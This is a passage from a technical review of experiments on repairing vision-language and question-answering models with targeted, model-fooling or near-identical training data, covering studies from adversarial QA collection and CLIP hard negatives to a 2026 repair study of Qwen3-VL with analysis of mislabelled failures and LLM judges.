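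Chen and colleagues tested the choice of prompts by repeating the procedure with captions from a stock-photo collection and with prompts imitating GenEval, a benchmark of objects, colours and positions. Each set supplied 357,300 training samples, all made by BAGEL and scored in the same way. BAGEL scored at least 0.5, the threshold for success, on every attempt for 20.4% of the GenEval-style prompts, compared with 4.7% of the targeted ones.

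| Training prompts | GenEval | DPG-Bench (long prompts) | WISE (world knowledge) | OneIG-Bench, written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.78 | 84.0 | 0.70 | 0.020 |
| Stock-photo captions | 0.79 | 84.2 | 0.66 | 0.008 |
| Imitations of GenEval | 0.82 | 83.2 | 0.70 | 0.006 |
| Targeted at weaknesses | 0.83 | 84.4 | 0.72 | 0.189 |

The targeted prompts gave the best result on all four outside benchmarks, including GenEval, where they beat the prompts that imitate it. This control is stronger than the one for VisionPsy-Nano because BAGEL made every picture and the same model scored them all, so no set had a better teacher. But the leads on GenEval, DPG-Bench and WISE are small, and the researchers report only one result per set.

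The improvement in rendering text within pictures is much larger. About a third of the targeted prompts asked for words in the picture, so the skill transferred to another group's prompts and scoring. But BAGEL already scored 0.244 on this test when it generated the picture directly, without a written plan. The training therefore recovered most of the ability that the model lost when it planned in words first.

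The targeted prompts alone were not enough. When Chen and colleagues trained on the same samples without weighting them by score, the result for written text was 0.010, lower than before training, and WISE fell to 0.68. All three weighted runs also made the pictures for a given prompt more alike, reducing diversity from 0.209 to between 0.141 and 0.147. The researchers ran only one round of sampling and training and leave open whether further rounds would add to the gains.

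## Experiments with model-fooling questions and near-identical pairs

Most of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. The targeted examples often came from a stronger teacher or matched the test's format, so it is hard to tell what the search for failures contributed. A text-only experiment isolates this effect better. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Training on the model-fooling questions usually improved performance on other questions of that kind but reduced it on a varied set of outside tests.

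### A randomised comparison

Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. One group tried to fool BERT and another tried to fool ELECTRA, two small language models trained to pick out answers from a passage. A third group saw no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages and earned a base pay of $0.75 per passage, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled a model. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

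The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions from the BERT group that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the BERT group's questions, and the third came from the group that worked without a model. Each passage had the same number of questions in all three sets.

They trained three models on each set, ten times each, and tested them on three older collections of model-fooling questions and 12 outside datasets, including biomedical, trivia and textbook questions. The table shows averages of their published scores, which are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the recorded answer.

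| Model trained | Training questions | Model-fooling tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| BERT | Random, from the same writers | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Written without a model | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | Random, from the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Fooled BERT | 20.6 | 29.5 |
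| ELECTRA | Random, from the same writers | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Written without a model | 20.6 | 35.9 |

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA all had their highest average scores on the outside tests after training on questions written without a model. Training RoBERTa on the questions that fooled BERT raised its scores by 8.5 points on the model-fooling tests and lowered them by 5.9 points on the outside tests. The same questions didn't improve BERT or ELECTRA on either kind of test.

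The writers of the random questions were also trying to fool BERT, so comparing these questions with the successful ones shows the effect of selecting for success. All three models scored higher on all 12 outside tests when trained on the random questions than when trained on the successful ones alone, so the selection itself was harmful. Wrong answers may be part of the reason, since mislabeled questions are more common among the successes, as they are among mined failures, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

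The questions that fooled BERT also covered a narrower range. In the validation data, 50 of them began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 of those written without a model. Writers had probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and names. In samples of 100 questions, the group trying to fool BERT wrote more that needed numerical reasoning. This may explain why DROP, whose makers also collected questions by trying to fool a model, was the main exception among the outside tests. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on DROP after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on those written without a model.

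Selecting only questions that had fooled BERT still hurt RoBERTa's scores when existing questions were mixed in. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside tests after training on 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the questions written without a model raised the average to 47.7, adding the random ones raised it to 47.0, and adding only those that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2.

This design avoids the main problems of a before-and-after comparison. Random assignment made the groups of writers similar on average, people supplied all the answers, and the training sets were the same size. The remaining difference was that some writers faced a model and earned a bonus for fooling it.

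The result may not carry over to today's VLMs. The models in the experiment had a few hundred million parameters, could only copy answers from a passage, and learned the task largely from these questions. A VLM that already answers questions well has less to learn from its repair data and might be harmed less if that data is narrow. The experiment also had only one round of question writing.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, 2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection and got a different result. Workers wrote statements that a passage either did or did not support. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed checks by other workers.

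The test consisted of about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model. For the first four rounds, training statements written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, training on statements written against the updated model gave 26% fewer errors than training on statements written without one. It also did significantly better than training on statements written against the fixed model, which is direct evidence that searching for new failures as the model changes can help.

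Two features of the design favoured this outcome. At least three other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers kept only the statements on which nearly everyone agreed. This removes many cases where the model seemed to fail only because the writer's label was wrong. The training and test statements were also about the same ten passages. Twenty rounds may cover most of what one can ask about ten passages, but they would cover much less of what one can ask about photographs in general.

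### Fooling models that answer questions about images

Early experiments with images also gave mixed results. In *Good, Better, Best* (2019), a system replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with more misleading ones. Training on these questions alone helped with misleading options but lowered accuracy on the original questions. With the original data mixed in, the loss was as small as 1.1%. In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020), the added examples were altered images and reworded questions that fooled the model but kept their original meaning. Training on them improved accuracy on ordinary questions too, perhaps because the changes didn't affect the subject matter.

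In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had workers write new questions about COCO photographs. For each photograph, a worker questioned the model that had won the 2020 Visual Question Answering (VQA) challenge until it gave a wrong answer, which took about five attempts on average. Other workers then confirmed that the answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the image and only from the image. Of 75,669 questions, 28,522 passed, and ten people answered each one.

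The resulting test, AdVQA, shows how specific some failures are to one copy of a model. The copy that the workers had questioned scored 10.3%. A copy with the same architecture but a different random start scored 26.6%, although the two were within about two points of each other on ordinary questions. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers had partly adapted to one copy, but also note that they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every model except the one the workers had questioned. Either way, the second copy's 16-point advantage could be mistaken for a repair, though it involved no training on the failures.

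Sheng and colleagues trained two other models on the validation questions. VisualBERT's accuracy on the test questions rose from 28.7% to 33.1%, and ViLBERT's from 27.4% to 32.9%. The test questions are about new photographs, but they were collected in the same way as the validation questions and had all fooled the same model. They do not report how the training affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

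Some of the gain may come from learning which answers are common. Giving the most frequent answer for each type of question would score 27.4%. On yes/no questions, always answering "no" would score 62.3%, while VisualBERT scored 55.5% before this training. A model could therefore improve just by answering "no" more often.

AdVQA scores can also rise without any model-fooling data. *Q* (2023) describes a method in which a model writes its own questions about unlabelled images and then trains on them. This extra training raised the model's accuracy by 6 points on AdVQA and by 2.1% on reworded ordinary questions.

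### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

In a broader study, *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) measured how much a VQA score depends on training on the same benchmark. They trained ViLBERT and a newer model, ALBEF, on one of four datasets at a time and tested them on all four. On every test, models trained on another dataset did worse than those trained on the test's own dataset. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, and the largest drops were on VizWiz, whose photographs were taken by visually impaired people. They conclude that the models mostly learned to solve particular benchmarks, not the general skill of answering questions about images.

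Part of the problem was that some versions of the models could choose only from a fixed list of common training answers. With a list from Visual Genome, a collection of questions about photographs, even a perfect model could score only 32.3% on VizWiz. But the models scored well below such limits, and a gap remained even when the test included only questions whose answers were on the list. Having people grade the answers instead of matching text narrowed the gap but did not close it.

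Current VLMs write free text and learn from mixtures of many datasets, so their drops may be smaller. Drops are still a risk when the repair data come from one benchmark's training questions, as they did for LLaVA and for AuditDM's task-specific runs.

### Near-identical captions and images

Other researchers built data around weaknesses that a whole class of models shares, such as trouble judging size, position and number. Much of this work concerns CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into vectors and scores the match by how similar the vectors are, but does not write answers. Many VLMs use CLIP or a similar model as their image encoder.

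In training, CLIP must match each image in a batch with its own caption. The captions in a random batch usually describe quite different things, so recognising the main object is often enough. The remedy is to add "hard negatives", which are false captions that differ from the true one in a single detail. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize*, used this loss for each image:

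loss = −log [ s(true caption) / (sum of s over the batch's captions + sum of s over hard negatives) ]

Here s is an exponential function of the similarity, and the batch's captions include the true one. Suppose s is 8 for the true caption, "two dogs", and the batch's other captions add up to 2. The loss is −log(8/10), or 0.22. Adding "three dogs" with an s of 7 raises the loss to −log(8/17), or 0.75, so training now pushes the model strongly to distinguish two dogs from three. A second loss term does the same for near-identical images.

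Peng and colleagues made such images by generating pictures of single objects, cutting the objects out, arranging them on a blank canvas and filling in a background that was consistent across the whole set. Their benchmark, SPEC, tests size, position, existence and number, with two to nine candidates per question. CLIP did little better than chance. They then fine-tuned CLIP on new sets made in the same way, on ordinary captioned images, or on both.

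| Training data | SPEC, choosing a caption | SPEC, choosing an image | Nine general datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.5 | 30.5 | 67.5 |
| Ordinary captioned images | 32.2 | 31.5 | 69.4 |
| Near-identical sets | 64.3 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| Both | 53.3 | 49.4 | 68.7 |

Training on the near-identical sets nearly doubled the SPEC scores but lowered scores on the general datasets by about five points. Mixing in ordinary images recovered most of that loss but reduced the gain on SPEC. Peng and colleagues point out that the mixture beat the original CLIP on the general datasets by 1.2 points. Training on ordinary images alone did better still, so including the near-identical sets still lowered the general scores slightly.

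The gain also depended on the task. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 83.4% when the model had to decide whether an image matched "there is a giraffe" or "there is no giraffe", but only from 51.2% to 53.1% when it had to choose the image that matched a single caption. Guessing would score 50% on that second task. A model that matched both captions to the picture with the giraffe would produce this result, so it may not have learned what "no" means.

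Peng and colleagues also tested the mixture on two benchmarks made by other researchers. On EqBen, which uses pairs of similar images, the share of fully correct pairs was 10.1% for CLIP, 11.1% after training on ordinary images and 11.7% after training on the mixture. On the relations part of ARO, a caption benchmark, the scores were 63.9%, 68.0% and 73.7%, in the same order. About two-fifths of the gain on ARO therefore came from training on ordinary images. The rest is harder to interpret because of how ARO's false captions were written.

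### Captions that reveal which one is false

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that many such benchmarks can be solved without the image. Simple rules had produced false captions such as "The grass is eating the horse". Two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, matched or beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten benchmark tasks by choosing the higher-rated caption.

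For the SugarCrepe benchmark, ChatGPT wrote fluent false captions, and people removed any that were true of the image. SugarCrepe then computed how much more plausible and grammatical each true caption was than its false partner. For each size of advantage, it kept as many items that favored the true caption as items that favored the false one. Text-only models then scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

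SugarCrepe allowed a fairer test of training with hard negatives. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO captions, with or without false captions generated by rules, and compared the resulting models on SugarCrepe and on a test whose false captions were also generated by rules.

| Change that makes the caption false | Rule-made test, ordinary training | Rule-made test, with hard negatives | SugarCrepe, ordinary training | SugarCrepe, with hard negatives |
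|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Swapping two words | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Adding "no" or "not" (SugarCrepe: adding a detail) | 61.2 | 99.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

Gains of 17 to 38 points on the rule-made test shrank to between 0.3 and 5.4 points on SugarCrepe. The 99.5% score is especially misleading, since a model could get it by rejecting every caption that contains "no" or "not". Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe's swapped-word items by 7.6 points, more than the hard negatives then added. People score about 99% on SugarCrepe, so much larger gains were possible.

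### Rejecting harmless rewordings

Even when the false captions are fluent, a model can learn to reject altered captions without checking them against the image if every altered caption in its training data is false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this by adding "hard positives", altered captions that remain true. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive.

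They made one hard positive for each of about 56,000 examples, by replacing a word with a near-synonym or swapping two phrases. A model passes only if it scores both true captions above the false one. The table shows results for replaced words. SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained with hard negatives.

| Model | Original caption beats the false one | Both true captions beat it | Only one true caption beats it |
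|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| CLIP with hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| CLIP with hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM led CLIP by 26 points, but by only two when the test also counted a harmless rewording of the true caption. On average, it scored that rewording slightly below the false caption. Of the seven existing models Kamath and colleagues tested, five were more inconsistent than CLIP on replaced words, a more mixed result than their statement that hard-negative training made models more inconsistent in almost all cases. Five of the seven also still beat CLIP on the stricter test. The training often brought real improvement, but far less than the usual scores suggested.

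Adding hard positives to the training reduced the problem, but the model still fell short of the 97% that people score on the same test. The improvement was also narrow. A model trained with both kinds of caption, but only on changes of word order, scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both word-order changes and replaced words. A model trained on hard positives alone made the opposite error, treating every alteration as if it preserved the caption's meaning.

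Li and Li (2025) later adopted the idea in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*. They used a language model to write one true and one false variant of each caption, and an image generator to draw both. They report an average gain of more than 8% for CLIP across four benchmarks, including a 7% gain on SugarCrepe.

Their method also drops comparisons in which the supposedly false caption scores far above the supposedly true one, to avoid training on generated data that may be wrong. But when the labels are right, this discards the model's most confident mistakes, which would be the most valuable examples for correcting it.

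### Choosing between two images

Showing two images with two captions removes both shortcuts from the test. Each caption is true of one image and false of the other, so a model cannot find the answer from the wording alone. For *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) built such sets from everyday scenes. A language model proposed a change to one object, attribute, number or position, and image generators made the change. LLaVA then answered questions about the resulting images, and the researchers discarded the 75% on which its answers did not match the caption. People checked all 2,084 test examples but not the 64,392 training examples.

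The researchers fine-tuned Idefics2, an open VLM with eight billion parameters, to choose the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. On their own test, the share of spatial examples it got fully right rose from 4.8% to 69.3%. Random guessing would score 16.7%, so the model must have had a systematic bias before fine-tuning, such as favouring one position in the list of options. Some of the gain probably came from removing that bias.

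Results on other groups' benchmarks help to show what the model learned.

| Benchmark | Choosing a caption, before → after | Choosing an image, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VisMin | 68.8 → 89.0 | 52.6 → 87.8 |
| SPEC | 74.4 → 76.2 | 60.5 → 76.6 |
| EqBen | 62.9 → 64.4 | 33.3 → 54.6 |
| Winoground | 47.3 → 47.0 | 33.8 → 35.8 |

On SPEC and EqBen, almost all of the improvement was in choosing the right image for a caption, not the right caption for an image. Both tasks use the same pictures and captions, so a model that had become better at seeing size or position should have improved at both. The simplest explanation is that Idefics2 had little earlier training in comparing images, and the new training brought this ability closer to its ability to compare captions. This skill is useful and transferred to images from other sources, but it is different from better spatial perception.

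Some results also suggest better perception. Scores rose from 68.0 to 74.4 on What'sUp and from 77.3 to 80.3 on VSR, two tests of spatial relations that use single images. They fell from 88.9 to 86.1 on VALSE, a test of captions, and also on MMMU, the college-level benchmark. Awal and colleagues suspect that the two-choice training format caused the drop on MMMU. They had not mixed in general examples because doing so would have taken more compute. Qi and Wang later used the same data as a baseline for a newer model, Qwen3-VL.

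Awal and colleagues also trained CLIP on their data, and the effects were very different from those on the other kind of model they trained. The share of their counting examples that CLIP got fully right rose from 18.2% to 72.3%, but the share of their spatial examples it got fully right stayed near 1%. Its score on CountBench, an outside counting test, rose from 33.7% to 49.8%.

For comparison, they trained another copy of CLIP on 637,000 SPEC examples. Its two SPEC scores rose from about 32% to 87% and 88%, but its CountBench score fell from 33.7% to 32.1%, although the SPEC examples cover number. On Winoground, which uses photographs and captions chosen by experts, the share of fully correct examples fell from 8.5% to 4.8%. These scores fell even though the researchers had picked the version of the model with the best average across the benchmarks. The model improved on both spatial tests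 and on EqBen, so some of the training transferred, but the SPEC scores were a poor predictor of which skills would transfer.

### Clocks with unfamiliar hands

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) made controlled changes to images of analogue clocks, which many VLMs misread. Online photographs of clocks often show 10:10, so models may see few examples of other times. The researchers generated clocks showing times from the whole dial, along with versions that had a distorted face or thin hands with arrowheads. They tested GPT-4.1 on 150 clocks of each kind, before and after fine-tuning.

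| Clock | Average error before | Average error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 232 seconds | 34 seconds | 85% |
| Distorted face | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds | 22% |

After fine-tuning, the model read ordinary clocks almost perfectly but was off by an average of 48 minutes when the hands looked different. About four-fifths of the error on these clocks, both before and after training, came from 45 clocks on which the model confused the hands, for instance by taking the hour hand for the minute hand. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model identified the hands by their thickness, a shortcut that works on ordinary clocks but fails when all the hands are thin.

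To check whether the arrowheads made the hands' directions harder to see, they showed the model clocks with only an hour hand. Its average error was 6.5 degrees with the normal hand and 8.1 degrees with the altered one, too small a difference to explain the errors on complete clocks. Confusing the hands explained only part of those errors. On the altered clocks where the model told the hands apart, its average error was still 882 seconds before training and 596 after.

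The researchers interpret the results as showing that the model failed to apply what it had learned to other clocks. However, they describe the training data as 300 random samples "from each of the datasets", which suggests that it included the altered clocks. If so, a few hundred examples were enough to refine a skill the model largely had, but not to replace a shortcut, even when they included clocks on which the shortcut failed. Training only on ordinary clocks would measure transfer directly.

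## A controlled repair experiment: wrong labels and wording cues

Much of the evidence on model-fooling data comes from older models, or from models that only match captions to pictures. In November 2026, Qi and Wang ran a controlled test on a current VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They trained it on yes/no questions it had failed, then varied the training data and the recipe to see what each part contributed. Its accuracy on held-out failures rose from 10.0% to 82.8%. But more than a third of the failures they checked by hand had a wrong recorded answer, and classifiers that saw only the wording of the questions, not the images, answered almost three-quarters of the held-out failures correctly.

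### Five kinds of question

A program wrote the questions from existing annotations. COCO marks objects from 80 classes in its photographs and has captions. *GQA* (2019) uses scene graphs for 113,000 images from COCO and Flickr. Each graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and their relations to one another.

The table shows one minimal pair of each type, slightly shortened, and the untrained model's failure rate on 500,000 pairs of that type.

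| Type | Recorded answer yes | Recorded answer no | Pairs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | Is there a lamp? | Is there a picture? | 14.2% |
| Attribute | Is there a white drape? | Is there a purple drape? | 25.9% |
| Spatial relation | Is there a car above a skateboard? | Is there a car below a skateboard? | 53.7% |
| Counting | Is there exactly one toilet? | Are there exactly six toilets? | 6.7% |
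| Negation | Is there a toaster to the left of a knife? | Is there no toaster to the left of a knife? | 10.7% |

For counting, the program took the true number from a caption and used it only if it matched the object annotations. The false number differed from the true one by at most five. Some negation pairs are about an object that is not in the image, which swaps the answers. The answer to "Is there a toaster?" is then no, and the answer to "Is there no toaster?" is yes.

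### Why failures collect wrong labels

One of the two researchers checked 100 mined failures, 20 of each type. The model was wrong in 45 cases and the recorded answer was wrong in 37. The other 18 were ambiguous. Wrong labels were most common for attributes (10 of 20) and object existence (9 of 20). With only 100 cases, the 95% interval for the overall share of wrong labels runs from 28% to 47%.

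The annotations are not nearly that bad overall. Mining concentrates their errors, because a correct answer scored against a wrong label looks just like a mistake. For yes/no questions, the size of the effect follows from two numbers: e, the share of questions with a wrong label, and m, the share that the model answers wrongly. Suppose that the two kinds of error are independent. There are then four possible outcomes:

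- The label and the model are both right, so they agree.
- The label is wrong and the model is right, which happens with probability e(1 − m). Mining collects this question.
- The label is right and the model is wrong, which happens with probability m(1 − e). Mining collects this one too.
- Both are wrong. With only two possible answers, they agree, and the question passes as a success.

The mislabelled share of the failures is therefore:

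e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)]

The table applies this to 10,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong labels.

| Model's error rate | Real errors collected | Wrong labels collected | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

As a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but the number of wrong labels in the same annotations hardly changes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of its failure set. Once the model makes fewer mistakes than the annotators did, most of its "failures" are correct answers, and training on the failure set mostly teaches it to contradict the image.

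An error rate of 5% is realistic for this kind of annotation. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled the 500 COCO photographs behind POPE, the object-presence benchmark, and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, an average of 5.5%. Many other labels were ambiguous. The errors included a scooter marked as a motorcycle and people missed in the background. Scene graphs have similar errors. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021), people scored four points lower on automatically altered GQA questions than on the originals, and mismatches between image and graph accounted for 3.5 of those points.

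The formula also roughly fits Qi and Wang's data. When the same researcher labelled pairs drawn regardless of failure, 9.3% of the answers disagreed with the recorded ones. The untrained model got 12.6% of the pairs in the resulting test wrong, so it erred on between 6.3% and 12.6% of the questions. With those values, the formula gives a mislabelled share of 42% to 60%. In the audit, 37 of the 82 unambiguous failures, or 45%, were mislabelled. The comparison is loose because the audit's figure is a share of pairs and the formula's is a share of questions.

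Label errors and model errors are rarely independent. A scooter that looks like a motorcycle to an annotator may look like one to the model too. Shared mistakes remove equal numbers of wrong labels and real model errors from the failure set, which pushes the mislabelled share further from one half. If e is 5%, m is 2%, and the label and the model are both wrong on 1% of questions, the share is 80%, compared with 72% if the errors were independent. For a weak model, the share falls instead.

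Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a more general formula, θ = πc/f, which doesn't assume independence. θ is the share of wrong labels among the model's failures, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, c is the share of mislabelled items that the model fails, and f is the share of all items that it fails. People have twice relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, so Guo could measure all four. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. An older classifier, ResNet-50, fails 23.5% of the images, and 27.6% of those failures have wrong labels, which makes c about 58%. On the other 42% of mislabelled images, the classifier reproduces the wrong label, probably because its training labels contained similar errors.

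Across 66 classifiers, the share of a model's mistakes that involved mislabelled images rose from 18% for AlexNet, one of the earliest, to 42% for the most accurate. Of the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. The same pattern appears in questions about images, though there the measure is low annotator agreement, a weaker proxy for wrong labels. On 19% of VQAv2 questions, fewer than half of the ten annotators agree with the official answer. That share was 44% among the questions that a typical VLM failed, and 66% among those that six VLMs all failed.

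Language models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of 15 benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. On most of these benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty questions or labels. Some failures were real, so discarding all the failures as noise would also have been a mistake.

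Human checking can undo the concentration of wrong labels among examples that models fail. ImageNet-A's makers started from images that a classifier got wrong and picked clear ones by hand. Guo found wrong labels in 10% of a sample from it, no more than in ImageNet itself. In AdVQA, where workers confirmed each question that fooled the model, 10.5% of the official answers were disputed, a smaller share than in VQAv2.

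### What the judges keep and discard

Qi and Wang had too many failures to check by hand, so they used three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash) to filter them. Each model answered every question from the image, without access to the recorded answer or the other models' answers, and could also reply "uncertain". They kept a pair only if the majority answer matched the recorded answer on both questions.

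The judges kept 33.1% of the 45,430 mined failures, contradicted a recorded answer in 57.8%, and reached no clear verdict on 9.0%. They also reviewed pairs drawn regardless of whether the target model had failed them, and kept 88.7% of those it had passed and 45.6% of those it had failed. This is further evidence that bad labels are concentrated among the failures.

The 100 hand-checked failures show what kinds of mistake the judges make.

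| Researcher's verdict | Failures | Kept by the judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 45 | 30 |
| The recorded answer was wrong | 37 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 4 |

The judges removed nearly all the wrong labels but also a third of the real errors. The design probably causes this imbalance. A wrong label gets through only if at least two judges make the same mistake as the annotator, after the target model has already avoided it. The judges only need to share the target model's mistake to discard a real error, and VLMs have many weaknesses in common. In 12 of the 15 real errors they discarded, a majority of the judges contradicted a correct label.

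The filter keeps a failure only if most of the judges get it right, so it probably removes the failures that even strong models share, which may be the ones most worth repairing. The repair score doesn't reflect this omission, because the held-out failures passed through the same filter. The omission would matter more for a target model as strong as its judges, because they would be more likely to share its failures.

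Adding more judges might not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The number of independent votes is usually calculated as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21, at which ten judges count as 3.5. With correlations in this range, Qi and Wang's three judges would count as roughly 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes, but this is only a rough estimate because both correlations were measured on text.

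Filtering by the target model's own confidence would take fewer resources, on the theory that a confident "failure" is probably a wrong label, but it works less well. Given one example with a wrong label and one other failure, the model is more confident on the wrongly labeled example 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researcher also checked 100 verified training pairs after the program had written their answers. Of the 200 answers, 176 were fully correct, 10 stated something false, and 14 belonged to uncertain or ambiguous questions. Five of the false answers were about counting, where the true numbers come from captions.

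These checks have limits. The researchers calibrated the judges on the same 100 mined failures, so the judges could do worse on new cases. One researcher made all the human labels in the study. On 200 questions that came up twice during labelling, that researcher gave the same answer both times for 194, which shows consistency but wouldn't reveal a misreading made both times.

### Corrective answers, weighted loss and replay

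After judging, 15,000 verified pairs remained, 3,000 of each type. Qi and Wang trained on 12,000 of them and split the rest evenly into two held-out sets. A program generated the training answers from templates, filling in the detail that differs between the two questions. For the counting pair above, the answers are "Yes, the image shows one toilet" and "No, there is one toilet, not six."

Writing out the fact has a cost. The average answer is about 11 tokens long, and ordinary training gives each token equal weight, so the decisive "Yes" or "No" gets only 9.2% of the total. The researchers therefore gave it extra weight in the loss for each question:

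loss = (w·ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L) / (w + L − 1)

Here ℓₜ is the usual loss on token t, L is the length of the answer and w is the weight of the first token. They used w = 2, which raises that token's share to 16.9%. The loss for a pair is the average over its two questions.

One-word answers would have repaired slightly more of the held-out failures (84.0% compared with 82.8%), but they also made the model say "yes" too readily. On the corrected labels from Neuhaus and Hein, the share of answers that were "yes" rose from 44.1% to 51.7%, and the share of "yes" answers that were correct fell from 92.4% to 81.3%. Qi and Wang had preregistered a rule that chose the answer style by repair accuracy, but they overrode it when it picked the one-word answers.

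Half of the total loss comes from the repair pairs and half from 12,000 replay examples. A third of the replay examples are image descriptions, about a quarter are open-ended questions, and another quarter are ordinary yes/no questions. The rest are text-only instructions, charts and school science. Replay is based on the theory that forgetting is a change in the model's predictions on earlier material, so training can keep those predictions from changing. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in language models.

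The effect was large here too. Without replay, the model repaired 84.1% of held-out failures, slightly more than with replay. But it answered "yes" to 65.2% of the object-presence questions, and only two-thirds of those answers were right.

### The repair score and its controls

The main result is an average over five training runs, which ranged from 82.1% to 83.5%. A model trained on the replay examples alone passed 9.9% of the held-out failures, about the same as the untrained model, so more training in general does not explain the result. Qi and Wang also converted 12,000 of VisMin's image edits into the same yes/no format. Training on those raised the score only to 27.0%, so training on just any minimal changes does not explain the result either. That comparison favours Qi and Wang's own data, which came from the same generator as the test.

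Besides the repair score, the researchers measured accuracy on the 747 unconditioned pairs, and on the held-out failures with each photograph replaced by a black image. They also ran five development benchmarks, which they consulted while choosing the recipe, and four outside benchmarks, which they didn't use for any choice. Accuracy on the unconditioned pairs rose from 87.4% to 92.4%, almost entirely because of gains on spatial relations. This improvement is real but much smaller than the repair score suggests.

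### Training without the judges

To measure the effect of verification, Qi and Wang trained the same model with the same recipe on 12,000 mined failures that had not passed through the filter. The judges had seen 3,202 of these pairs for other reasons and contradicted the recorded answer in 62.3% of them.

| Test | Untrained | Unverified failures | Verified failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures | 10.0 | 76.0 | 82.8 |
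| Unconditioned pairs | 87.4 | 80.8 | 92.4 |
| Unconditioned negations about absent objects | 88.0 | 4.0 | 65.9 |
| NaturalBench (paired questions and images) | 37.0 | 39.3 | 39.9 |
| HallusionBench (hallucination) | 42.9 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| RePOPE (object presence) | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.0 |

Leaving out the judges lowers repair accuracy by 6.8 points, which someone on a tight budget might accept. But the unverified model also does worse on the unconditioned pairs than it did before any training. It now gets wrong 17.6% of the pairs it used to get right.

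Nearly all the loss was on negation pairs, where accuracy fell from 88.7% to 37.8%. That drop alone would have lowered the overall score by about 10 points, but gains on spatial relations offset part of it. For a photograph with no toaster in it, the model now gets the pair "Is there a toaster?" and "Is there no toaster?" wrong 96% of the time, for example by answering "no" to both.

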